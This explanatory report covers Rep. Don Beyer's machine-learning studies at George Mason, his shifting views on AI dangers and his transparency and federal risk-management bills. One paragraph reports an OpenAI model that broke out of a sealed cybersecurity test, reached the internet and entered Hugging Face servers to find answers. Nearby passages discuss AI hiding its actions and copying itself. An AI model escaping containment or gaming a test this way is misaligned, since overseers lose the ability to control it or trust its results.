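# Congressman Don Beyer's machine-learning studies and his views on AI risk

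## Who Don Beyer is and what he studied at George Mason University

Don Beyer (born June 20, 1950) is a Democrat who has represented Virginia's 8th district in the US House of Representatives since January 2015. The district lies across the Potomac River from Washington and includes Arlington, Alexandria, Falls Church and part of Fairfax County. Beyer earned an economics degree from Williams College in 1972 and spent about four decades building up his family's car business. He was lieutenant governor of Virginia from 1990 to 1998, lost a race for governor in 1997, and served as Barack Obama's ambassador to Switzerland and Liechtenstein from 2009 to 2013. In the fall of 2022, at 72, he enrolled at George Mason University, a public university in Northern Virginia, to pursue a master's degree in computer science with a concentration in machine learning. He has since become one of the House members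 most involved in AI policy, and his public remarks have shifted from enthusiasm, with some worry about jobs and misinformation, to warnings about human extinction.

### Where a House member can work on AI

Beyer's titles in AI policy carry less power over bills than they may suggest, because House committees control bills and he holds his AI posts elsewhere. Each committee covers a fixed subject area and can hold hearings, compel witnesses to appear, rewrite bills and vote to send them to the full House. A bill that its committee ignores usually dies. Beyer sits on Ways and Means, which handles taxes and trade, and on the Joint Economic Committee, a panel of House and Senate members that studies the economy and cannot send bills to the floor. Many AI bills go to other committees, such as Science, Space, and Technology, where he chaired the space subcommittee in 2022.

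In 2024, House leaders appointed Beyer to the House AI Task Force, a temporary group of 24 members from both parties who would study AI and recommend what to do about it. The task force could propose laws but had no power to advance them through the House. Beyer was also vice chair and later co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, a less formal group that members join voluntarily because they share an interest in AI. The caucus cannot pass or amend laws, but members use it to hear from experts and find allies for their bills. It had very few members when he began his studies. WTOP, a Washington radio station, reported in March 2023 that it had grown from about six members to 40 in a year.

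Few members of Congress have any training in AI. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, is an exception, with a master's degree in AI from UCLA. In late 2025, Beyer counted two scientists with PhDs among the 535 members of the House and Senate. An April 2024 Associated Press story, which ran as The Christian Science Monitor's *Part-time student, full-time congressman. Rep. Don Beyer is learning AI*, reported that other members learn from expert staff, lobbyists, and offices Congress created for the purpose, such as the Congressional Budget Office. Kenneth Lowande, a University of Michigan political scientist who has studied expertise in Congress, told the AP that members have "interest groups and lobbyists banging down their door" to brief them. To address this lack of expertise, Beyer has also backed a Congressional Office of Technology, a push his office announced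 in October 2026 in *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*.

### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence loosely refers to computer systems that do things that normally require human thought. Machine learning, the part of it that Beyer set out to study, means building computer systems that learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. George Mason University's graduate course *Machine Learning* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that a program uses past observations, most often a set of examples, to do better in the future. Most of today's prominent systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A foundation model, such as one behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and has many uses. A frontier model is one of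 the most capable AI models at a given time.

The terms for the dangers of AI overlap. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which could lead to either outcome. The alignment problem is the difficulty of ensuring that an AI system's goals match what its makers intend.

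### The coursework, 2022 to 2026

Beyer told the journalist Scott Nover, in *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*, that his interest began in the early 1980s, when he came across discussions of pattern recognition. He first tried to study AI formally through a Stanford course on the online platform Coursera, but he could not code and had never taken linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. "It was quickly over my head," he recalled in December 2025 on George Mason University's podcast *The Future of Fusion Energy and AI with the Hon. Don Beyer*. He later visited an AI lab at Mason Square, the university's site in Arlington, and asked whether he could take sessions. The lab's instructor told him that he would need about seven more classes first, according to George Mason University's *U.S. Rep. Beyer Talks Science, Technology, Policy in Class* (2022), so he registered for them.

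Beyer seems to have enrolled out of personal interest before questions about regulating AI came up, although the AP story places his enrollment after them. George Mason University says he enrolled in fall 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November. Beyer told Federal News Network that the degree "started as just a personal pursuit", growing out of a love of puzzles and math problems, and he told Nover that AI became a much bigger topic for Congress when he was already partway through.

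Beyer began with mathematics. In November 2022, after speaking to a policy class at the university, he mentioned that he was taking a course with a multivariable calculus exam. By March 2023 he had finished calculus and multivariable calculus and was partway through discrete mathematics. He told WTOP that he needed about seven prerequisites in all and hoped to have the degree within three years, or by early 2026. He told Fox News that same year that he had two or three undergraduate courses left and should start the graduate ones in fall 2024. He said it was humbling to find how much mathematics and computer science he still had to learn "just to qualify for a graduate program".

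He kept pushing back his estimate of when he would finish. When he spoke to Federal News Network, apparently in mid-2023, he was on his fifth course and said he had 11 left, which would take about three and a half years. The master's alone requires ten graduate courses, according to George Mason University's *MS in Computer Science*, so he was allowing for roughly one more prerequisite, but he ended up taking five.

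Scheduling may be part of the reason. The first courses were almost entirely online, apart from tests for which he had to show identification and hand over his phone, and he did much of the homework on weekend mornings. From September 2023 he had to attend in person. In January 2024 he told FedScoop, in *Leading AI-focused congressman on legislative prospects for the tech*, that he had classes on Mondays and Wednesdays and a lab at 9:30 on Thursday mornings, which clashed with hearings and upset his staff. He was studying object-oriented programming that semester. "Don't ask me what that means," he added. He had reached his fifth course within about a year of enrolling, but the next five took roughly two and a half years.

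When Beyer recorded the university podcast on December 8, 2025, he was days away from the final exam in his tenth undergraduate course. He said he had needed ten to be "semi-qualified" for the graduate program. He planned to take his first graduate course, Computer Science 531, in January 2026.

For more than three years, Beyer was taking undergraduate courses to qualify for the master's program, so the usual description of him as a graduate student in machine learning was wrong during that time. He said so himself in most interviews, but the error persisted. The university's own 2022 article described his courses as "graduate level", and FedScoop reported that he was "getting a master's degree" in his spare time. In May 2026 the host of the podcast Practical AI introduced him as a student in a PhD program, and Beyer thanked him without correcting the mistake. The episode's description also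 contains it, but the page for his first appearance on the show, Changelog's *Don Beyer*, gives the right degree. In 2023 he had talked about possibly pursuing a doctorate after the master's, perhaps applying machine learning to suicide prevention.

His progress since January 2026 is unclear. *Beyer Sounds Alarm as VA Retreats From Surveillance*, by the local reporter Nick Gatz, still described him as pursuing the master's in September 2026 and named no course. If he takes the ten graduate courses no faster than he took the undergraduate ones, he will finish in 2029 or later.

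### What the courses teach

Beyer has named only some of his ten courses, but the entry requirements narrow down the rest. CS 531 requires CS 310 and CS 367 or their equivalents, according to George Mason University's *Course Details* (2025). George Mason University's *Computer Science (CS)* describes CS 310 as a course on data structures, the ways a program arranges information so that it can find and change it efficiently. It describes CS 367 as a course on how a computer runs a program, down to memory and machine-level instructions. Both build on earlier programming courses. An older catalog, George Mason University's *2015-2016 University Catalog* (2015), also required applicants to have two semesters of calculus and a substantial course in discrete mathematics. Undergraduate credit earned to fill gaps in this preparation did not count toward the master's.

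Of all this, calculus bears most directly on AI. To train a neural network, engineers run it on examples and compute a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. The loss depends on every weight in the network. Multivariable calculus supplies the partial derivative for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would change if that one weight moved slightly and all the others stayed where they were. The training program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times:

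new weight = old weight − step size × partial derivative of the loss

A toy model with one weight, *w*, multiplies its input by *w*. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the model's answer is 2 and the loss, the squared error, is 16. The derivative of the loss is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* from 1 to 2.6. The model's answer is then 5.2, and the loss falls to 0.64. Companies train large language models by applying refinements of this step to billions of weights.

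Discrete mathematics, which is less directly related to machine learning, covers logic, sets, counting and proof. Computer scientists use these to show that a procedure is correct or to work out how long it will take. Programming lets a student read the code that trains a model and see how little of the model's eventual behavior anyone wrote into it.

The undergraduate courses do not cover that last point. A programmer can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to lines that somebody wrote. But nobody writes a trained model's weights by hand, and reading the training code will not reveal what the model has learned. Someone who has debugged ordinary programs is well placed to appreciate this difference, but would need graduate courses to study it at George Mason. George Mason University's *Machine Learning Concentration* requires one course on data mining and one on machine learning. Deep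 learning, the study of neural networks with many layers, and advanced natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, are electives. No course on the list has safety or alignment in its title. CS 531 would not have brought Beyer much closer to studying trained models, since the syllabus for George Mason University's *CS 531* (2023) covers systems programming in the language C, data structures and the Unix operating system.

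In the interview with Nover, apparently from spring 2024, Beyer described his coursework as "Mostly math and coding, so far" and said he had "more than a generalist's understanding of neural networks". Both may well be true, but if so, much of that understanding probably came from his reading and his conversations with researchers rather than his classes.

### What Beyer says he got from it

His most specific example dates from January 2024, when FedScoop asked whether the complicated supply chain behind AI systems would cause trouble for his bill on how federal agencies manage AI risk. Beyer answered with the concept of inheritance, from his programming course. In object-oriented programming, a class is a template for a piece of software, and a new class can inherit the code of an existing one. "You're going to have inheritance everywhere in the industry," he said, and it was best to get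 on top of it early. The comparison is good up to a point, because many products run on a few foundation models, and a flaw in the original can pass to everything built on it. But it makes AI models sound easier to inspect than they are. A programmer can often open an inherited class and read it, while a company that builds on someone else's model may have no access to its workings, and could not simply read them if it did.

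A few months later he told the AP that learning to code, with its step-by-step thinking, was helping him think differently about "how you put together an office, how you work a piece of legislation". He also said the classes helped him understand AI's problems with bias and unreliable data, and its promise for uses such as cancer diagnosis.

By December 2025 he was more modest. When the podcast's host, David Ramadan, asked whether being a student again had influenced how he thought about policy on new technology, Beyer said, "Yes, although in subtle ways." He first mentioned his classmates, most of them between 18 and 22. He found them serious, hard-working and kind to "this old guy who is overdressed for class," and they made him optimistic about the country. He also talked about jobs. He put unemployment among recent college graduates at nine percent and said that AI was replacing entry-level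 workers first, including coders. He could have picked up that worry from a newspaper, but he was also spending his weeks among people who would soon be looking for those jobs. When he discussed existential risk later in the conversation, he recommended a book and did not mention any class.

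## What Beyer has said about the dangers of AI

### 2022 and 2023: jobs, misinformation and unexplained answers

At first Beyer talked about AI mainly as a way to save lives. EqualAI's podcast episode *Can the U.S. Congress Create Legislative Frameworks to Support AI Development* probably dates from 2022, since its description introduces him both as a master's student and as chair of the Joint Economic Committee, a post he held until January 2023. The description mentions two of his hopes for AI, suicide prevention and better treatment of long covid, and refers to "potential harms" without listing any. His hope of preventing suicide was personal, because a young man on his staff had died that way, to the surprise of family, friends and colleagues, as Flynn (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *A 72-year-old congressman goes back to school, pursuing a degree in AI*. Beyer thought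 machine learning might find a thousand subtle markers in the histories of people who had died by suicide, and so warn clinicians.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, Beyer told Fox News that the most obvious danger of AI was job elimination, and gave copy editors and low-level programmers as examples. He also brought up misinformation, though as a lesson from social media, where people had believed Russian and Chinese falsehoods because nobody had a way to sort them from the truth. He did not yet want any particular rule. He said lawmakers were "all still babes in the woods" and should look for AI's disadvantages first and then "figure out if we need to regulate and how."

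A few months later he told Federal News Network that the concern he most wanted to work on was that AI systems cannot explain their answers. He was drafting a bill that his office called "Show Me Your Work", a reference to math professors who want to see how a student got the answer. The comparison makes the problem sound easier than it is. A student's written steps usually show how the student reached the answer, but a chatbot can write plausible steps that had little to do with how its network produced the result. He did not bring up extinction in either interview.

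In August 2023, Beyer was unsure that the tools to rein in AI existed yet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Leading House Democrat advocates new agency to regulate AI* (2023). If he did favor a new agency then, as the headline indicates, he was less keen on the idea by January 2024, when he told FedScoop that NASA, the Defense Department and the Fish and Wildlife Service would need very different kinds of oversight. He was also reluctant to endorse "yet another federal bureaucracy." He thought a new body made more sense internationally, perhaps under the United Nations or similar to the World Trade Organization.

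### 2024: "I don't know"

In the same FedScoop interview, Beyer said job elimination was "by far" the biggest danger in the short term. In the long term he saw existential risk, though he was still trying to work out how real it was. He thought it "really irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible. Many people in the industry had told him the risk was not real, either because artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) was very far off or because someone could always unplug it. Beyer said he did not want to be "calmed down by people who don't take the risk seriously," and compared them to people who ignore climate change or nuclear weapons.

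His proposals did not yet reflect this worry. ARLnow's *From the classroom to the Capitol, Rep. Beyer helps lead charge* reports that he said in February that Congress was concentrating on current threats rather than predicting future ones. "We can't regulate the math or the computer science," he said, only end uses, such as a biased decision or an invasion of privacy. He wanted nothing heavy-handed, partly because intelligence officials had told lawmakers that the country must not lose the AI race to China. Regulating end uses makes sense for a biased hiring tool, which does harm when an employer uses it. It would do little about loss of control, because a dangerous system could escape from its developer during training or testing, before it had any end use.

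In April he called himself an "AI optimist" in an Associated Press story that ran in The Christian Science Monitor. He said no robots with red eyes would be coming any time soon, but there were "other deeper existential risks that we need to pay attention to." The story then lists mass job losses, biased results and deepfakes as examples, none of which would end humanity. He may have meant extinction and the reporter may have supplied the examples, or he may have been using "existential" loosely. When Nover asked for his biggest concerns that spring, he kept to the short run and named deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Changelog introduces his first appearance on the podcast Practical AI, on May 29, by describing his studies and his bills.

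He was much clearer in a speech at the French embassy in Washington. ARLnow's *Bias, deepfakes and “Skynet”-style risks are among Beyer’s AI priorities* gives no date for the speech, but it was probably in the fall of 2024, because Biden was still president and the 14 bills Beyer expected to pass seem to be the dozen or more that lawmakers endorsed shortly before the November election. He compared the danger of a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "We have to treat it as real," he said, and not pretend that machines would never be so smart. He sometimes felt that his small role on the 24-member task force was "making sure we don't forget about the existential risks."

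Yet he told the same audience that the American approach was "a very light touch" and that none of the 14 bills was specifically regulatory. He wanted a new Geneva Convention on AI, accepted by every country, to address the larger danger. WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* covers a radio station's event from around the same time, where he talked about deepfakes, hallucinations and keeping doctors in charge of medical decisions. The report doesn't mention extinction. He seems to have taken the risk seriously by then without raising it at every event.

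### 2025 and 2026: "ever more scared"

Less than a year after reassuring business leaders that Congress would not hold them back, Beyer sounded more worried about AI at a forum held by a Democratic business group in Northern Virginia. Annandale Today's *Rep. Beyer calls for more regulation of AI* is also undated, but his complaint about Donald Trump's "past six months" and a mention of a resource fair he had hosted for federal workers and contractors "in March" point to the summer of 2025. "As we move forward, I get ever more scared about AI," he said. He warned that the race to be first in AI might turn out to be "the race to be the first to lose control." He said that even the smartest developers did not know why their systems worked, and that nobody could be sure such machines would not become conscious. He wanted kill switches, meaning built-in ways to shut a system down, and he wanted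 to slow development "until we figure out how to build it safely."

In December 2025 Beyer gave George Mason University his fullest account of the danger. He said his constituents were more anxious than excited about AI and worried about jobs and privacy. He added that people might use AI to make smallpox on a desktop DNA machine or to build other weapons. He also asked how anyone could know that a superintelligence, a machine smarter than people, would share people's wishes. Like computer scientists, he called this the alignment problem. He compared humanity's position to that of the large animals that people wiped out when they reached new continents. When the host said he was scaring the audience more than reassuring it, Beyer recommended the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

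Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on the alignment problem for many years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book in September 2025. It became a bestseller and drew news coverage such as KPBS's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Soares told the political writer Yascha Mounk that the "it" in the title is artificial superintelligence. He and Yudkowsky argue that developers cannot choose exactly what AI systems end up wanting, because they grow the systems through training rather than designing each part. They argue that a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would use the planet's energy and materials in ways that left no room for people, and that humans could not stop it. They want an international halt to work on superintelligence.

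According to Beyer, Soares had said that even the most enthusiastic AI leaders put the chance of AI ending civilization at perhaps 10%. "We can't ignore that," Beyer said. Soares and his coauthor, Yudkowsky, go further and think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

Beyer's list of dangers had grown by the time of Practical AI's *U.S. Congressman Beyer on AI challenges facing America and the World* (May 14, 2026). He said he had assumed that existing defenses against hackers would hold until quantum computers arrived, but that Anthropic's Mythos model began to unravel them as soon as it was introduced. He also worried about surveillance, scams aimed at old people, and weapons that fire without human approval, which he feared would beat weapons that wait for it. He said Congress needed to "at least touch on existential risk" because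 almost everyone's constituents brought it up, and added, "I don't want it to be real."

This time he did not ask for a slowdown. He pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, two of the field's most prominent scientists, had not signed an open letter calling for a pause, and said this was largely because they did not think one would work. He liked a more recent statement, which he credited to experts Pope Leo had gathered, that nobody should build superintelligence until people know they can control it and the public wants it. But he found it "hard to know how to make that actionable." He proposed a series of small bills, including one that would make large developers test their models, and again called for a new Geneva Convention. In September 2026 he helped lead a letter urging Congress to act on recent AI security incidents "before true catastrophes occur," according to *Trahan,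 Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

### How well his arguments hold up

The comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and climate change shows why it proves little that most people feel safe from AI. Most people rarely think about the 1,600 nuclear weapons that Beyer said the United States has aimed at others, yet those weapons could still be "the end of humanity." But the comparison is not evidence that AI is dangerous. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities and scientists have measured global warming for decades, while the case that superintelligence would kill everyone rests on reasoning and on the behavior of weaker systems. The comparison does support what Beyer was arguing in January 2024, which was only that Congress should learn about the risk.

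Beyer never really answered the objection that general AI is far off. He could have said that a long wait gives people more time to prepare, but his experience with Mythos is a better reply. He had expected breaking into computers to stay out of reach until a different technology matured, and he was wrong. That is only one ability, but people who are confident that general AI is decades away could be wrong in the same way.

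The other objection, that someone can always unplug a dangerous system, holds only if its operators notice the danger and accept the consequences of a shutdown before the system reaches computers they do not control. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity test, broke out of an environment its developer had believed was sealed, got onto the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. People could still shut it down, and as far as anyone can tell, it was only trying to pass the test. Beyer's call for kill switches in 2025 implies that unplugging could work if companies prepare for it. But a switch would be of little use against a system that could hide what it was doing until it had copied itself elsewhere.

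Beyer took the point about large animals from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* but changed it slightly, saying that people killed "anything that would compete with us." Diamond argues that the big animals of Australia and the Americas had evolved without fear of people and were easy to hunt, although some scientists blame changes in climate instead. Diamond's version supports Beyer's argument better, because the hunters wanted food and had no plan to exterminate anything. Similarly, an AI could destroy people while pursuing something else, without hating them or even seeing them as rivals.

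Unlike mammoths, which did not build their hunters, people build AI and can test it and choose what to train it for. The analogy fails if developers can solve the alignment problem, which means reliably giving a system the goals they intend and checking that they have done so before it becomes too capable to correct. If they can't, having built the system will not help them much. Beyer was right to ask how anyone would know, but the comparison with animals does not answer that question.

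The argument from a 10% chance is simple arithmetic. With about 8 billion people alive, it comes to

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million expected deaths,

before counting anyone who would otherwise have been born later. The exact figure hardly matters, since a 1% chance would still mean 80 million. The trouble is that nobody has calculated the 10% from past cases, because there are none. It is a guess by people who know the technology well, some of whom also profit from it. That seems to me too weak a basis for an exact policy but quite enough to justify serious precautions.

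Beyer's remarks about consciousness are less helpful. In 2025 and again in 2026, he suggested that the danger might begin when machines become conscious, since nobody knows how consciousness arises. But a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster without awareness. Chris Benson, the host of Practical AI, reminded him that intelligence and consciousness are different. Beyer had put it better in December, when he asked about machines smarter than people "whether they have consciousness or not."

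The Geneva Conventions are an imperfect model for the AI agreement Beyer wants, because they protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in wartime but do not provide for inspecting anyone's weapons. An agreement to control AI would have to be more like a nuclear arms treaty, with some way for China and the United States to check on each other. Beyer has not said how that would work, but he is right that American rules alone would not protect Americans from a system that somebody else builds.

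### What stayed the same

Beyer's hopes for medicine and science hardly changed. In 2023 he said he hoped AI would detect pancreatic cancer earlier, and described a friend who had lived with the disease for seven years and died two months after doctors found it. In January 2024 he was excited about AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and could speed up drug development. At the embassy he predicted that most people there would live to 100 and their children to 120. In May 2026, even after all his comments about extinction, he still called himself a major optimist and imagined a world with so much cheap energy and so many goods that economists would have to ask what was still scarce.

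Beyer's hopes for AI are consistent with his fears about it, because a system powerful enough to cure cancer might also be able to do terrible harm. The prospect of cures explains why he finds it hard to support stopping AI development, since a pause would delay them.

He also worried about jobs throughout, and his forecasts grew more pessimistic. In February 2024 he said that earlier technological revolutions had always ended with more jobs than before, but that this one would give people far less time to adapt. That fall he still thought it fair to expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. By May 2026 he was citing predictions by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could displace 25% to 50% of white-collar workers within two to five years. He was unsure that everyone would fit into the caring and teaching jobs that might remain. He still wanted "light touch" federal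 regulation.

### Obernolte and Lieu

Technical training does not necessarily make members of Congress worry about extinction. Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, told Flynn in December 2022 that people unfamiliar with the subject think its biggest drawback is "evil robots with red laser eyes." People who get closer, he said, find drawbacks that are "even more substantial" but also "more subtle." He went on to talk about consumer protection, privacy and the need not to stifle innovation. In April 2024 Beyer also dismissed robots with red eyes, but he then brought up "existential risks."

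Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford, has been far more alarmed than Beyer. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. In an August 2026 article, he argued that AI is already too powerful and needs a kill switch "before disaster strikes." According to his office, his AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the government order a shutdown in an emergency.

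Obernolte, who had the most training in AI, was the calmest of the three, at least in 2022. His party may explain some of that, and so may the date, since he was speaking only weeks after ChatGPT came out. But in July 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set the first federal safety rules for frontier models. In September he and Lieu signed Beyer's letter.

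Experts outside Congress also disagree about the risk. In early 2024, Beyer heard people in the industry dismiss it. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that several current employees backed him. A senior Democrat who spoke to Solender anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker admitted that Congress needed to understand AI better, but hoped that a special committee would do the learning so that the lawmaker's own staff would not have to.

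## His bills on transparency, standards and research access

Beyer's main AI bills date from 2023 and early 2024, when he was still unsure how real the existential risk was. They deal mostly with biased or wrong answers from AI, the government's own use of AI, and the cost of AI research. Only the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act relates at all directly to catastrophic risk, and it would require companies to disclose dangers but not to remove them.

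### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

This bill would make the largest AI developers publish information about how they train and test their models. Beyer introduced it in December 2023 with Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and introduced a rewritten version in March 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The original bill probably grew out of the "Show Me Your Work" bill he was drafting in 2023.

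Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the rules would apply to any company or nonprofit that offers a foundation model meeting at least one of four tests:

- More than 10 million people use the model each month, including through other companies' products.
- Users download it more than 10 million times a month.
- The developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, counting any later fine-tuning.
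- It is very good at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, the economy, public health, consumers or civil rights, or someone could easily modify it to be.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. A model that has one trillion weights, uses all of them on every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need

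6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations,

which puts it just over the line. The fourth test has no number attached. It could catch a small model with few users that happened to be excellent at hacking, but the bill doesn't explain how anyone would measure that.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, would have a year from enactment to write the detailed rules, in consultation with NIST (the US standards agency), the Commerce Department and the White House science office. The rules would take effect 90 days later, and the FTC would review them every year.

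A company running a chatbot with 40 million monthly users would fall under the rules because of its user count alone. It would have to summarize where its training data came from, perhaps web pages, licensed news archives and users' conversations, and disclose whether it keeps what people type. It would also have to describe the rough size and makeup of the data, the languages the model supports, the model's intended uses, the risks the company foresees, and how the company monitors and responds to harmful incidents. Finally, it would have to report benchmark results and the computing power it used, and explain how the chatbot handles questions on risky subjects such as home loans, medical advice and biological weapons.

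The company could put much of this in its system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model. If a tutoring business with 12 million users built its product on the same model, it would link to the chatbot company's disclosures and describe only its own significant changes.

The public might see less than this, because the FTC would decide which items companies must publish and which they must only submit to the agency. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he didn't want companies "giving away their secret sauce" (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026), so the bill calls for summaries and descriptions and would not force anyone to release code, weights or the training data itself.

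The bill would not open the "black box" either, although Beyer used that phrase to promote both versions, most recently in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026). If a bank rejected a loan application on a model's recommendation, the applicant could find out how the model generally performs on loan questions, but not why it recommended against that loan. Beyer's more modest claim, that the bill would help people judge whether to trust a model for a particular use, seems right.

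The FTC would treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, for which it can already seek civil penalties. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. The agency would have to give a company at least 14 days' notice that the rules cover it before taking action, and small or new businesses would get three months without penalties.

"Fully open-source" models are exempt, but the bill does not define the term. Many developers release a model's weights but keep its training data private. If those models count as fully open-source, the bill would exempt most of the models that the download test seems designed to catch. That would matter for catastrophic risk, since a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

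### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The House's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* would have covered far smaller services and focused much more on copyright.

| | December 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers with over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, if the model could pose a serious risk | Providers that meet any of the four tests above |
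| Deadline for the rules | Nine months | One year |
| List of disclosures | The FTC must consider each item | The FTC must include each item |
| Copyright | Information to help owners enforce their rights | No mention |
| Open-source models | The FTC considers alternative rules | Exempt if "fully open-source" |
| Money for the FTC | $10 million in 2025, then $3 million a year | None |

The user threshold rose more than 300-fold, which spares startups and focuses the rules on the companies most likely to build frontier models. But the FTC would get no new money for the work.

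Both versions cover benchmark results and foreseeable risks. The later one adds testing and incident monitoring to the subjects the rules must address, and calls for transparency both before and after a model goes on sale. Its list of risky subjects now includes nuclear and radiological weapons, national security and threats to critical infrastructure. The earlier list mentioned only "biological or chemical synthesis" and cybersecurity among the subjects that could involve mass harm.

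In other ways the new version requires less. Companies would no longer have to explain how they filtered and labeled their data. Under both versions, a company would report what it has done to bring its model into line with NIST's guidance or a similar government-approved standard, but the 2026 bill would let it use its own specification of how the model should behave instead.

The redaction provision, also new, could undo some of what the bill adds on dangerous abilities. Companies could black out whatever was necessary to protect public safety or national security if they briefly justified it. Keeping a recipe for a pathogen off the internet makes sense, but the provision covers documents that companies send to the FTC as well as those they publish, so the agency might not see the most worrying test results either.

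### Reactions to the transparency bill

Industry's response was mixed. TechNet, a large trade group, told Bloomberg Government that its members support federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC who now works at the tech-friendly Abundance Institute, thought companies might be wary of letting the FTC write those rules while it faces accusations of politicization. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank, said the bill seemed more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than transparency. The bill doesn't give private citizens a new right to sue, but authors and artists already suing AI companies could use the disclosures as evidence.

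Those authors and artists would get less from the 2026 version than from the 2023 bill. In a release printed in the Falls Church News-Press (2023), Beyer and Eshoo said their earlier bill would help copyright owners decide whether to take action. The current bill requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources, so a novelist might learn that a company had trained its model on books but not whether hers was among them. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA still endorsed the bill.

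Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates for AI safeguards, also endorsed it. Its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, argued that transparency gives companies a reason to compete on safety. That could work for faults that customers notice and care about. It is less promising for catastrophic risk, because customers have little reason to avoid a chatbot that is unusually good at designing viruses.

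California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, goes further on this point by requiring large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, which Beyer's bill does not. His bill also seems not to cover models that a developer uses only internally, so it would do little about a system that escaped human control before release. In November 2026 Beyer joined Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in proposing broader AI safety legislation, described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

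The 2023 bill had four Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans, and AIP's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after its introduction. The new bill has had Republican support from the start, and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania became its second Republican cosponsor within a week. U.S. House of Representatives records show that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Beyer doesn't sit. It was still there at the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026), and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

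Voluntary transparency has advanced more easily. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 35–0 for the READ AI Models Act, under which NIST would develop templates that companies could choose to use to document their models. Mandatory disclosure has support in the Senate too. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that four senators, two from each party, proposed their own bill that September, also to be enforced by the FTC.

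### The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act

Beyer has also tried to influence companies through government purchasing. In January 2024 he joined Ted Lieu, the lead sponsor, and two Republicans to introduce a bill requiring federal agencies to follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The framework divides this work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. For example, an agency that wanted software to flag suspicious benefit claims would put someone in charge of the software's risks, identify who could be harmed by a wrongly flagged claim, test how often the software makes that mistake, and decide whether to fix, restrict or abandon it.

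The House's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2024* would give NIST a year to write guidance for agencies. The White House budget office would then have 180 days to make agencies follow it, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would have another year to add the requirements to contracts. If each step took the full time allowed, the purchasing rules would arrive about two and a half years after enactment.

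Companies would have to attest that they met NIST's standards before an agency could buy AI from them. Contracts would also require them to provide enough access to their data, models and parameters for proper testing, whereas the Transparency Act would not give anyone that access.

Beyer told FedScoop that month that imposing standards on the whole private sector would be hard and slow, but that federal contracting offered "an easy trigger." He hoped companies would take the government's choice as a sign of how to behave responsibly. Axios (2024) reported that industry groups and academics had been pushing for the bill for similar reasons. President Biden had already put the idea into an executive order, but Beyer pointed out that the next president could reverse it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

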